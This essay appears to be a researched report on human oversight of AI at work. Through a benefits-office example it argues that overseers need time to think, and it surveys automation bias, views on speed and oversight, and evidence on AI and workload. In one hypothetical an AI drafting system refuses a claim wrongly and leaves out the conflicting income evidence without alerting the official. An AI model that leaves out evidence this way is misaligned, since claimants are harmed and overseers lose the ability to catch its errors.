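# Time to think and human oversight of AI at work

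## What does overseeing an AI system involve, and what takes the time?

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks what an AI system produces or does, and has the power to change, reject or stop it. A radiologist does this when she reviews a scan on which software has marked a suspected bleed, and a programmer does it when he reads code that a model has written before using it. More loosely, anyone who follows a chatbot's notice to check important answers is also overseeing AI. The usual phrase is "human in the loop", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to several older fields. In aviation, the human had to prevent harm that the automation might cause. In the debate over autonomous weapons, a person had to authorise the consequential act. In machine learning, people labelled data and corrected outputs so that a model could learn from them. The phrase still carries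 all these meanings, and people who use it often misunderstand each other.

Definitions of oversight require more than a person's presence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), defines it as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues, in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely or less severe. They also argue that an organisation has to appoint an overseer, train her and give her the conditions for the job, including available time. How much time she needs depends a good deal on when in the process she is involved.

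### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

Imagine an official in a benefits office. An AI system drafts a decision letter for each housing support claim, and her job is to check the drafts.

In the strictest arrangement, the overseer must approve every letter before it leaves the office. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this overseer to a gate, because the process produces no decision without her. They reserve the term "human in the loop" for this case.

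The office could instead send the letters by default and have her monitor them on a screen, with a button to hold any she doubts. She is then "on the loop" and is compared to a switch, because she can redirect the process but it runs without her. These two arrangements are adjacent levels in a widely used scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats this as one more step when the person's role has changed in kind. If she is slow to check a letter, it now goes out even if it is wrong, instead of waiting for her approval.

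Or she may see the letters only afterwards, in a weekly sample. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) worked this way, reading logs of students' chats with an AI and giving feedback on its answers. The study predicts that this kind of review will become more common because it scales better to systems that act on their own. Review counts as "afterwards" when the output has already taken effect. If the office holds the week's letters until she has gone through them on Friday, she can still stop any of them, and Baum and Laux class that as live monitoring with a delay. Once the letters have gone out, she can only improve the next batch, and somebody has to find the people the office wrongly refused.

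None of these arrangements is best in every case. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision is the strongest and slowest form of oversight, and it turns into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. Monitoring is more efficient but depends on vigilance, which fades, and a reviewer who looks only at overall performance finds out late about harm to any one person. The book recommends combining them according to the stakes, for example by keeping individual approval for claims above a certain value or for vulnerable people. The EDPS concentrates on oversight of the running system because a person can still act before the output has consequences.

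Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for the work of someone who is prepared and positioned to watch the process and step in, and they read the EU's legal demand for effective oversight of high-risk systems the same way. They would not apply the word to a bare duty to click "approve", and they are right. Ordinary usage is looser, though, and an approver who really examines each draft surely provides oversight too.

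### Checking one claim

Suppose the official has to approve every letter. A claimant has declared an income of €1,150 a month, but his bank statement shows €1,900 arriving in March. The limit for support is €1,300, and the AI system has drafted a refusal that treats the March figure as his monthly income, without alerting the official to the conflict. The refusal is wrong, because his employer explains in a letter on the last page of the file that €750 of the March payment was one-off back pay, which the office's rules don't count. The EDPS uses a conflict between income records and declared income as its example of a case that a system should pass to a human with an alert, and it warns against assuming that systems will do so.

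She first reads the file and forms her own view on whether he qualifies and on what grounds. If she is careful, she reads the draft only after that and compares it with her view. The draft is a refusal, but she thinks he qualifies, so she goes back to the bank statement and the employer's letter, and perhaps phones the employer to ask whether the extra payment will recur. Then she decides and records her reasons so that a colleague or a court can follow them.

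Gaube and colleagues describe the same work in general terms, as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, and documents her rationale. They treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. They list too little time as one reason she might miss a cue. The employer's letter is such a cue, and it can help the claimant only once somebody reads it.

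Suppose the office buys a faster model, and the time to draft a letter falls from one minute to two seconds. None of her steps gets shorter. She still reads, forms her view and weighs the difference at her own pace, and the phone call still takes as long as the employer takes. She could have the system write up her reasons too, but then she would have another text to check.

AI can still help her in ways other than being quick. It can save her searching by putting the two conflicting income figures side by side, or by moving the employer's letter to the top of the file. A summary of the file is more doubtful, because it is another output of the same sort of system. If it leaves out the back pay, an official who reads only the summary can't tell. Explanations attached to the draft may not solve this problem either. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*,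 reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to make their decisions more accurate.

### How long the reading takes

Reading is the one step with a well-measured speed. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and arrived at an average of 238 words a minute for adults silently reading English non-fiction. If the claimant's file runs to 1,500 words, a single reading takes

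1,500 ÷ 238 ≈ 6.3 minutes,

and that is before any thought about what it contains. Most adults fall between 175 and 300 words a minute, which gives a range from 8.6 minutes down to 5.0.

For this job, 6.3 minutes is probably a little short. The participants were mostly university students, and in one study that also tested people from outside the university, the students averaged 248 words a minute and the others 218. At the slower rate, the file takes 6.9 minutes. Brysbaert also left out studies of proofreading and of studying a text to retrieve facts, which are closer to the official's task than reading for comprehension or fun. Carver, an earlier researcher, put reading to pass a multiple-choice test at 200 words a minute, or 7.5 minutes for the file. That number is only a hint, because Brysbaert finds little evidence for Carver's idea that readers shift between several fixed speeds. But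 an official who has seen the same forms many times knows which paragraphs never change, and she may well be quicker than a student reading an unfamiliar text.

Psychologists used to quote 300 words a minute as the normal reading speed, and people have used that figure to work out how long contracts and legal cases take to read. An office that used this figure would allow five minutes for this file, about a fifth less than the reading takes.

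She could skim the file. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reports that skimming can be two to four times as fast as ordinary silent reading, which would cut her reading time to between 1.6 and 3.2 minutes. But she would also understand less, and would be likely to miss a one-off payment that is explained only on the last page.

As a rough guess, suppose the draft letter has 300 words, which take 1.3 minutes to read, and that thinking, comparing, looking things up, deciding and writing take another five minutes. With the time to read the file, each claim then takes 12.6 minutes, so she can check about 35 in a working day of seven and a half hours with no breaks. The faster model saves her at most 58 seconds of waiting per claim, and none if drafts are already queuing. If her manager sets a target of 70 claims a day, she has just over 6.4 minutes for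 each. After reading the file once, she has about eight seconds left for the draft, the decision and the reasons.

### Intuition and deliberation

Her thinking is much harder to time than her reading. Psychologists commonly distinguish between intuition, which is fast judgement made with little effort from habit or pattern recognition, and deliberation, which is slow, effortful reasoning that weighs evidence and alternatives. Theories built on this distinction are called dual-process theories, and the two kinds of thinking are also known as "System 1" and "System 2". *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) illustrates the distinction with a standard puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The answer that first comes to mind is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair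 $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. On the traditional account, people who get it right do so by stopping to check their first answer. In the benefits office, the equivalent of the ten-cent answer is to refuse because €1,900 is over the limit.

The sharp division between the two kinds of thinking is in dispute, even among people who find it useful. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend it, but they define deliberation as thinking that draws on working memory and lets a person think through hypothetical cases. Deliberation is usually slow, but slowness isn't part of their definition. If they are right, the time the official spends on a file doesn't alone prove whether she deliberated.

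De Neys disputes a different assumption, that intuition cannot produce certain answers. In the experiments he relies on, people answer a problem immediately, typically against a deadline or while holding something else in memory, and then answer it again with as much time as they like. Those who give the right answer the second time have often given it the first time too. He also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which limits on deliberation cut accuracy on classic reasoning problems from 62% to 52%, so more than half the answers were still correct. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, reply that this evidence leaves little reason to keep the distinction between intuition and deliberation.

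The official's first impression may be right, and a second look won't always improve on it. After years of handling claims, she may sense at once that an odd €750 looks like back pay. Even if she is correct, she still has to write down why she overruled the draft, and that takes deliberation. In *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* (2025), De Neys counts justifying an answer among the functions of deliberation, along with controlling and generating responses and regulating one's thinking.

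The reviewer also has to know when to slow down. De Neys thinks the older theories don't explain how people know this. If people have to deliberate to detect that an intuition is wrong, something must trigger the deliberation before they have detected anything. A violated expectation will trigger it, as when a colleague contradicts what you took for granted. But a fluent draft that looks like the last forty violates no expectation, so the reviewer may read it without slowing down.

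### Overreliance, automation bias and anchoring

If the official approves the refusal, she will have followed wrong AI advice, which researchers would call overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) contrasts this with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Experimenters usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. The overall share of good decisions can hide it. Suppose 95 of every 100 drafts are correct and she signs them all unread. Then 95% of her decisions will be correct, even though she has accepted every wrong draft. Appropriate reliance, as Raees and Papangelis use the term, requires her to tell the correct drafts from the incorrect ones.

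Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a benefits worker sees "income verified" in a draft and so never opens the bank statement. Romeo and Conti distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion without checking it elsewhere, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. They also report, from earlier reviews, that undue trust grows as the output gets harder to verify. In a benefits office, output is harder to verify mostly when there are more pages to read.

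Even an official who opens the bank statement can be anchored, which means staying too close to the first answer she has seen, here the AI's. Suppose that in another case the AI drafts a demand for repayment of €1,840. She would have arrived at €1,100 from the file alone. But because she saw the draft first, she strikes out the one item that is plainly wrong, finds the rest more or less reasonable, and settles on €1,700.

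## Why might oversight fail without time to think?

At 70 claims a day, the benefits official has about eight seconds left for each claim once she has read the file. Most people would say that she isn't really overseeing anything at that pace. The reasoning behind this reaction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human oversight is worth having only if the overseer can catch the system's errors and act on them.
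2. When an error looks plausible, she can catch it only by forming a view of her own from the evidence.
3. Forming that view takes time, and it takes no less time when the AI gets faster.
4. So if an office produces more AI output per overseer and gives her no more time to review it, her oversight will sooner or later exist in name only.

The conclusion says "sooner or later" because an office may have some slack to use up first. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as an inequality,

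V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time that one proper review takes, and C is the time the reviewers have. In the benefits office, V is 70 a day, L is 12.6 minutes and C is 450 minutes. The official would need 882 minutes and has 51% of that, so she can review half the claims properly or all of them badly. Naito offers the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and in most jobs L would be hard to pin down. But it does make clear what a faster model changes. It can raise V, and C stays where it is until somebody hires another official.

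Even at 70 claims a day, she would notice a letter in the wrong language or a repayment demand for €18 million, so "in name only" is a little too strong. The argument is about errors like the refusal that counts one-off back pay as monthly income, which she would miss because nothing in the letter itself looks wrong.

An official who signs a decision without reading the claimant's file shows him little respect. Holding her responsible for errors she had no time to find is unfair to her, and it can shift blame away from whoever set her target. These points weaken one objection to the first premise, which is that a human signature has value in itself because it respects the claimant's dignity or gives him somebody to hold responsible.

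### Who has made the argument

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, raised the worry about speed long before language models existed. In his published lecture *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a machine may finish its task long before anybody understands how it works, so that human criticism comes too late to matter. In one example, a bottle factory is programmed to maximize productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that our understanding of machines must keep pace with their performance.

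In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied this to operators in process plants and on flight decks, whom automation leaves to watch the system and take over when it fails. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation, and can't make a well-informed decision without time to check and think. Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate people can follow, even when that is less efficient. Her claim is very close to the third premise and the conclusion.

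Lack of time is only part of her complaint. She also pointed out that engineers often bring in a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, and then ask a human to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. She called this an impossible task, and more time wouldn't change that.

The debate over autonomous weapons linked human oversight to deliberation. The roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) for governments discussing such weapons under a UN convention. In his account, people who reason quickly and automatically tend to accept whatever a computer suggests and to ignore missing evidence. For example, they might mistake a man firing a rifle for a hostile target, when a quick look around might reveal that he is shooting at a wolf that hunts his goats. Deliberation could correct the mistake, but it needs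 attention and memory, and pressure to decide quickly disrupts it. Sharkey therefore lists sufficient time for deliberation among the necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

Sharkey distinguishes five levels of control, from a person who deliberates before starting any attack to a weapon that attacks with no human involvement. He rejects the level at which a person has limited time to veto an attack. He also rejects the level at which the program picks a target and a person must approve it, citing an experiment in which operators who worked this way became less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. If the same holds in a benefits office, requiring an official to approve every letter isn't enough, however long she has. Sharkey does accept that a person might choose from a list of targets, if she deliberates about them.

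*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes a broader criticism of human oversight that relies little on time. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, of which twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He found that they all assume people can oversee algorithms reliably, and that most research contradicts this. In his view, the policies give a false sense of security and move the blame from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff. He therefore supports the first premise of the argument and reaches a conclusion much like its fourth line, but his reason is that people judge algorithms badly. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. If Green is right, giving reviewers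 more time may not make oversight work. He would rather have agencies justify each algorithm in public before they adopt it.

In *Slow AI and The Culture of Speed*, Kozlowska (2021) draws on the sociologist John Tomlinson's work on speed to argue that meaningful human control often requires slowing a system down so that its user can pause, think and then act. She recommends that designers make the system wait while a person interprets the result and consults other experts. She doesn't want everything to be slower, and is happy for videos to load quickly. The essay doesn't test whether the pause improves people's decisions.

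Camden and Dubois (2026), in *EY: we found your biggest AI blind spot*, use "tempo gap" for the point at which machines begin to move faster than people can comprehend. Both work for EY, a consultancy that advises companies on deploying AI, and they base their commentary on experience with clients and give no data. Most of their examples are about customers, such as a traveller who is rebooked automatically before she can compare the options, rather than about people overseeing AI.

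Recent papers put more weight on volume. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes users who have to follow an agent's many intermediate actions, which appear faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) discuss companies that build AI with AI. They consider approval without comprehension "meaningless", and expect the volume of output to overwhelm reviewers long before any single piece of it is too hard for an expert. They propose an oral examination in which the people responsible for a piece of work would have to explain it to an independent auditor without help from an AI. If they couldn't, development would stop.

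In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to whole governments. They argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade, while people and their institutions speed up far less. They imagine the last hundred years replayed at ten times the speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine technology changing at its actual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think AI advisers might help significantly, though human brains and institutional schedules would still slow decisions.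 The analogy with the benefits office is loose, because a government can prepare for some decisions years ahead, and nobody knows the L for a decision about a new weapon.

### Experts often judge well at speed

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who make life-and-death decisions in seconds and usually consider only one option. They recognise the kind of fire they are facing and act. If an expert overseer can do the same, she doesn't need the time that the third premise requires. The behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, goes further and suggests that expert intuition is arguably the main value an overseer brings. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that warnings of an American nuclear attack were false.

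In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, tried to settle their differences about when such intuition deserves trust. They agreed that the situation must contain regular cues to what is going on, and that the expert must have had a long time to learn those cues, with good feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

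The benefits official may well meet both conditions for claimants' mistakes, which she has seen for years. She is less likely to meet them for the AI's mistakes, because these may change whenever the office buys a new model, and she may never find out that a refusal she approved was wrong.

Expert intuition also depends on having the evidence. A fire commander can see and hear the fire, but an official in a hurry sees mainly the draft. She may recognise €750 as back pay immediately, but only if she has opened the bank statement. Even if expertise cuts her thinking time to almost nothing, she still has most of the reading to do. The third premise therefore holds in a weaker form: experts need less time than novices, but a faster model doesn't reduce the time they need.

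### Checking can be much quicker than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to give 8,633 takes a while by hand, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes a few seconds. If checking AI output were generally like this, a reviewer could keep up with a much faster model. The second premise would be wrong too, because she could confirm the answer without working it out herself.

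The argument doesn't apply to fields in which a mechanical check can establish that an output is correct, and Naito excludes them. In other fields, automatic checks can take over part of a reviewer's job. In the benefits office, software can confirm that the items in a repayment demand add up.

Other parts of the job have no such shortcut. Whether there is one depends on what the draft asserts. Suppose the AI system drafts an approval and cites the employer's letter on the last page as proof that €750 was back pay. The official can turn to that page and confirm it in half a minute. Now suppose that it drafts the refusal and doesn't mention the letter. To confirm that the draft has left nothing out, she has to go through the whole file. Citing evidence makes the approval quicker to check, but the system can't cite a letter it has overlooked.

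Checking may even take longer than doing the work. Green argues that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. Bainbridge reports a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. Like the multiplication example, these points don't hold for all tasks. The second premise is safest as a claim about outputs that depend on scattered evidence and judgement, which covers much office work but not all of it.

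### Time is useless without competence, authority and motive

An official who doesn't know the back-pay rule won't find the error even if she has an hour to look. If she knows the rule but can't overrule the draft, finding the error won't help the claimant. And if her bonus depends on how many letters she sends, she may not look for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats these as problems of role design and says that an overseer has to be competent, want to do the job well, and work somewhere that rewards her for doing so.

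People who formally have the last word can still lack the authority to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Sometimes reviewers have no authority at all. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm, so more time to study it would have made no difference.

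People tend to avoid mental effort when they can. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which this held across a wide range of tasks and participants. A reviewer with ten spare minutes may therefore spend them on email instead of checking the AI's work. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article on the World Economic Forum's site, warns that people may also lose competence when AI does the work that used to maintain it.

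All of this is true, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is that time is necessary for oversight, not that it is sufficient. It does mean that a manager who adds five minutes per file hasn't necessarily solved the problem. The other conditions can't replace time either. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But an official who has only eight seconds can't check more, however accountable they feel.

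Green's evidence is harder to answer. If people usually make things worse when they override an algorithm, a reviewer with more time might override it more often and do more damage, and reasoning alone can't rule that out.

### Delay has victims too

Suppose that 70 claims arrive every working day and the official checks 35 of them properly. After 20 working days, 700 claims are waiting, and a person who applies that day will wait 20 working days for an answer. Some of the people waiting will fall behind with the rent. Most of their drafts were probably correct on the day they applied.

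The same objection comes up in war. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that soldiers and pilots under time pressure fail to weigh all the relevant information, often with disastrous results, and suggests that autonomous weapons could in theory help in such cases. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces may permissibly use some systems that select and engage targets with no human input at the time. In business, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes, oversight can undermine the main selling point of AI agents, which is that they work on their own.

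These points show that the drawbacks of oversight are sometimes too great, but not that an overseer can do without time. Bainbridge accepted that the drawbacks are too great when failures develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors. She wrote that such failures need a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

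People can also do some of the thinking beforehand. Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons, modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care. Commanders would deliberate at length about what a system may do, and authorise it before the fighting starts. The benefits office could do something similar by letting the AI system grant straightforward claims and send every refusal to the official. If half of the 70 claims are straightforward, she has 35 left, which is as many as she has time for. Some of the automatic grants will be wrong, and the office will have to decide in advance how many it can tolerate. This also works only if the people who write the rules have foreseen the cases that matter, and they may not have thought of back pay.

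One could go further and argue that a token check is enough if the AI makes fewer errors than people do. Naito replies that the number of harmful errors can still rise if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. That may be right for patent applications or court filings, which anybody with a chatbot can produce in bulk. It is less convincing for housing support, because a faster model doesn't increase the number of people who need help with the rent. The office might have a good case for automating those decisions, but it should make that case openly rather than point to the signature of an official who had eight seconds to review each one.

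### Which premises are empirical?

The first premise is mainly a judgement about what oversight is for, and no experiment will settle it. Researchers can test whether overseers catch errors and act on them by planting known errors among real drafts and counting how many get through.

The claim that reviewers need an independent view to catch plausible errors can be tested. An experiment could plant both obvious and plausible errors in a draft, then give some reviewers only the draft and others the whole file. If reviewers with only the draft caught the plausible errors nearly as often as those with the whole file, the claim would be false. Asking some reviewers to decide before they see the draft would also test whether the order matters.

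Researchers could test the claim about time by randomly assigning reviewers different amounts of it and recording the share of errors they catch. If the argument is right, that share should fall steeply once reviewers have less time than the reading takes, though time beyond that point may add little or nothing. If the share doesn't fall however little time reviewers get, the argument is wrong. Researchers should also count the correct drafts that reviewers wrongly reject. If extra time only makes reviewers reject more drafts, correct and incorrect alike, Green's diagnosis is the better one. To test the claim that review time doesn't shrink, researchers could compare reviewers with and without AI tools that search or summarise the file. That claim is wrong if reviewers with the tools take less time and still catch as many errors.

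The conclusion applies to a workplace only if output per overseer rises and review time doesn't keep up. Records from before and after an employer brings in AI would show whether this is happening there, if they include how many items each person reviews and how many minutes she spends on each.

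## Does AI give workers time or take it away?

Most people who use AI at work say that it saves them time, typically an hour or two a week. Few of them seem to gain time to think, because most use the saved time for more work. Oversight depends on how many minutes a person has for each item she checks, which the large studies of AI at work don't measure. They do measure hours, pace and fatigue, which give some idea of whether people have gained or lost room to think.

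### How much time AI saves

In March 2026 the US government asked people who had used AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter saved less than an hour, 31% saved one to two hours, and 30% saved three or more. One in ten saved nothing, and 3% needed extra time because of AI.

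A few workers save far more time with AI than the rest. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online survey of 20,275 American workers that summer. A third of them use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour or more a week. The 9% who say it saves them eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved.

The average saving is a small share of the working week. In a survey of 5,512 Korean workers, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found that users' working time fell by 3.8% on average, and that about half of users saw little or no change. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving in Denmark at 3%. In a 40-hour week, that is 91 minutes in Korea and 72 in Denmark.

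These are all people's own estimates, and people can be wrong even about whether they saved any time. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but people may still misjudge how long their work takes.

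Some of the time AI saves goes on fixing its output. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, reported in a January 2026 survey that employees lose nearly 40% of the time AI saves them to rework, such as correcting, rewriting and verifying what it produced. Workday also sells AI tools. The survey counts verification as a loss, but that time is useful if people are meant to check AI output.

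### Where the saved time goes

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024 for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. The survey covered eleven occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including office clerks, teachers and software developers. Among chatbot users, 85% moved the time they saved to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure, with some giving more than one answer. The 30% are the most encouraging group for oversight because some of them may have used the time to check their work more carefully, though others may have just produced more of it.

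Chatbots also created work. Even where employers did nothing to promote them, 12% of users reported new work. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Many teachers, for example, now had to detect homework that students had written with AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of them. So some of the saved time goes to oversight, though nobody measured whether it was enough.

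In Korea, by contrast, Suh and Oh found almost no correlation between the time workers saved with AI and the change in their output. They concluded that workers mainly took the savings as "on-the-job leisure", meaning breaks and idle time. They suggest this is because many employees have fixed quotas and can relax if they finish early. If they are right, AI can give workers spare time that they could use to think.

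However, the share of time at work that users spent on such leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points, about half an hour in a 40-hour week and a third of the time they saved. Also, 36% of users said their output had fallen, which doesn't fit well with the idea of an efficiency gain.

The two surveys differ partly in whom they covered. The Korean sample represents the whole workforce, including shop staff and machine operators. The Danish one covers desk jobs much like the benefits official's, so it is probably the better guide to workplaces where people check AI output. A large field experiment cited in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) falls somewhere between the two. Office workers in that experiment saved time without any detectable change in their mix of tasks.

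A small increase in workload can use up the time AI saves. Suppose AI saves the benefits official 3.8% of her 37.5-hour week by drafting her emails. She gains about 85 minutes, enough to check seven more claims properly. If her manager keeps the target at 175 claims a week, she has almost half a minute more for each, but if the manager adds ten claims, she has less time for each than before.

### Inside one technology company

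Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the Haas School of Business at UC Berkeley, watched saved time turn into extra work at a US technology company with about 200 employees. Surveys can't show how this happens. From April to December 2025, they observed on site two days a week and conducted about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* El Observador's *Descubren un aumento “silencioso” de la carga laboral debido a la IA* reports that they also followed the company's internal message channels. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them.

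In an interview with Laura Counts of the Haas School, Ye said that she and Ranganathan had begun without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces work. Ye sat in on meetings and asked people to walk her through their workflows, including what they now did that they wouldn't have tried before. The two researchers found that people worked faster, on a wider range of tasks and over more hours of the day, often without being asked.

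Workers took on a wider range of tasks because AI filled gaps in their knowledge. Product managers and designers started writing code, and researchers took on engineering. Instant feedback encouraged them to try things, and their experiments gradually added up to work that might once have justified a new hire, though no manager had decided on this. Engineers then spent more time reviewing and correcting their colleagues' AI-assisted work, often through a chat message or a quick question at someone's desk. Companies can easily overlook this informal review when they plan how many engineers they need.

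Work also spread into breaks and evenings. People sent prompts at lunch, in meetings, or while a file was loading, and some sent one last prompt before leaving their desks so the AI could keep working while they were away. Because prompting felt more like chatting, they rarely thought of it as extra work. Some noticed only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them.

People also kept several tasks going at once. A programmer might write code by hand while an AI agent wrote another version, or run several agents during a meeting. Willison (2026), a software developer who finds his own work with AI exhausting, quotes the researchers' observation that people revived tasks they had long put off because AI could "handle them" in the background. People often felt momentum while working, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some told Ye that they felt busier and more stretched.

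Ranganathan and Ye describe a cycle in which AI speeds up some tasks, people come to expect that speed, and they rely on AI more to keep up, which leads them to attempt still more. One employee had expected to save time and work less, but told the researchers, "You just work the same amount or even more" (quoted in Landymore, *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI*).

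The study is good evidence that this can happen but weak evidence of how often it does. It covers one firm in an industry that is unusually keen on AI. There was no control group, so a similar company without AI might also have become busier in 2025. Because use was voluntary, the most eager employees may have shaped what the researchers saw, and it is unclear whether compulsory use would make the pressure better or worse. ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it* quotes the researchers calling the work "in-progress". They also didn't measure how well people reviewed work, so Ye's warning that constant switching can impair judgement is a reasonable prediction from what people told her.

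### Are people working longer hours?

Danish employment records suggest that chatbots haven't changed how long people work. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT. They found no effect on hours and could rule out an average change of more than 2%, even among people who used chatbots daily. But the records probably don't include work like sending a prompt over lunch, so they don't contradict what Ranganathan and Ye saw. The records also end before AI agents became common at work.

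American time diaries suggest instead that AI lengthens the workday. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used a government survey in which people log a whole day in 15-minute intervals. After ChatGPT's release, people in an occupation three quarters of the way up the ranking of exposure to generative AI worked 3.75 hours a week longer than before, relative to people in an occupation a quarter of the way up. Exposure means that a job's tasks resemble what AI can do, so nobody knows which of these people used it. The diaries also stop at the end of 2023. The difference is large for the first year of a tool that many of them had probably never tried at work, and something else about those jobs may explain part of it.

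ActivTrak, which sells software that tracks what employees do on their computers, has published several analyses of its customers' data. These vendor figures are hard to reconcile. *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) covers 163,638 employees and reports that the workday shortened by 2%, while multitasking rose 12%, weekend work rose more than 40%, and time for focused work fell to a three-year low. These are trends across all the employees, and AI is only one possible cause.

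Fortune (2026) reports a more relevant comparison, of 10,584 people before and after they adopted AI, in which the time they spent on every job responsibility rose by between 27% and 346%. These increases can't cover the whole working day, because even the smallest would stretch eight hours to more than ten. The categories probably overlap or leave a good deal out. Later in the year, Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reported that, among 9,140 office workers, AI users had workdays up to 90 minutes longer than other people's. Those workdays were measured as spans of time, which can include long breaks, and busy people may be more likely to start using AI.

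The Danish study is the strongest of these because it follows actual users and relies on official records. It makes a large rise in paid hours unlikely, at least in the first two years of chatbots. The working day could still have become denser, and there are signs of this in both the Berkeley study and ActivTrak's logs.

### Fatigue from supervising AI

A person can have the same hours as before and still be too tired to think properly. For *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,488 US workers. Those whose AI work needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the example of reading and interpreting text that a model has written, which is much of what the benefits official does.

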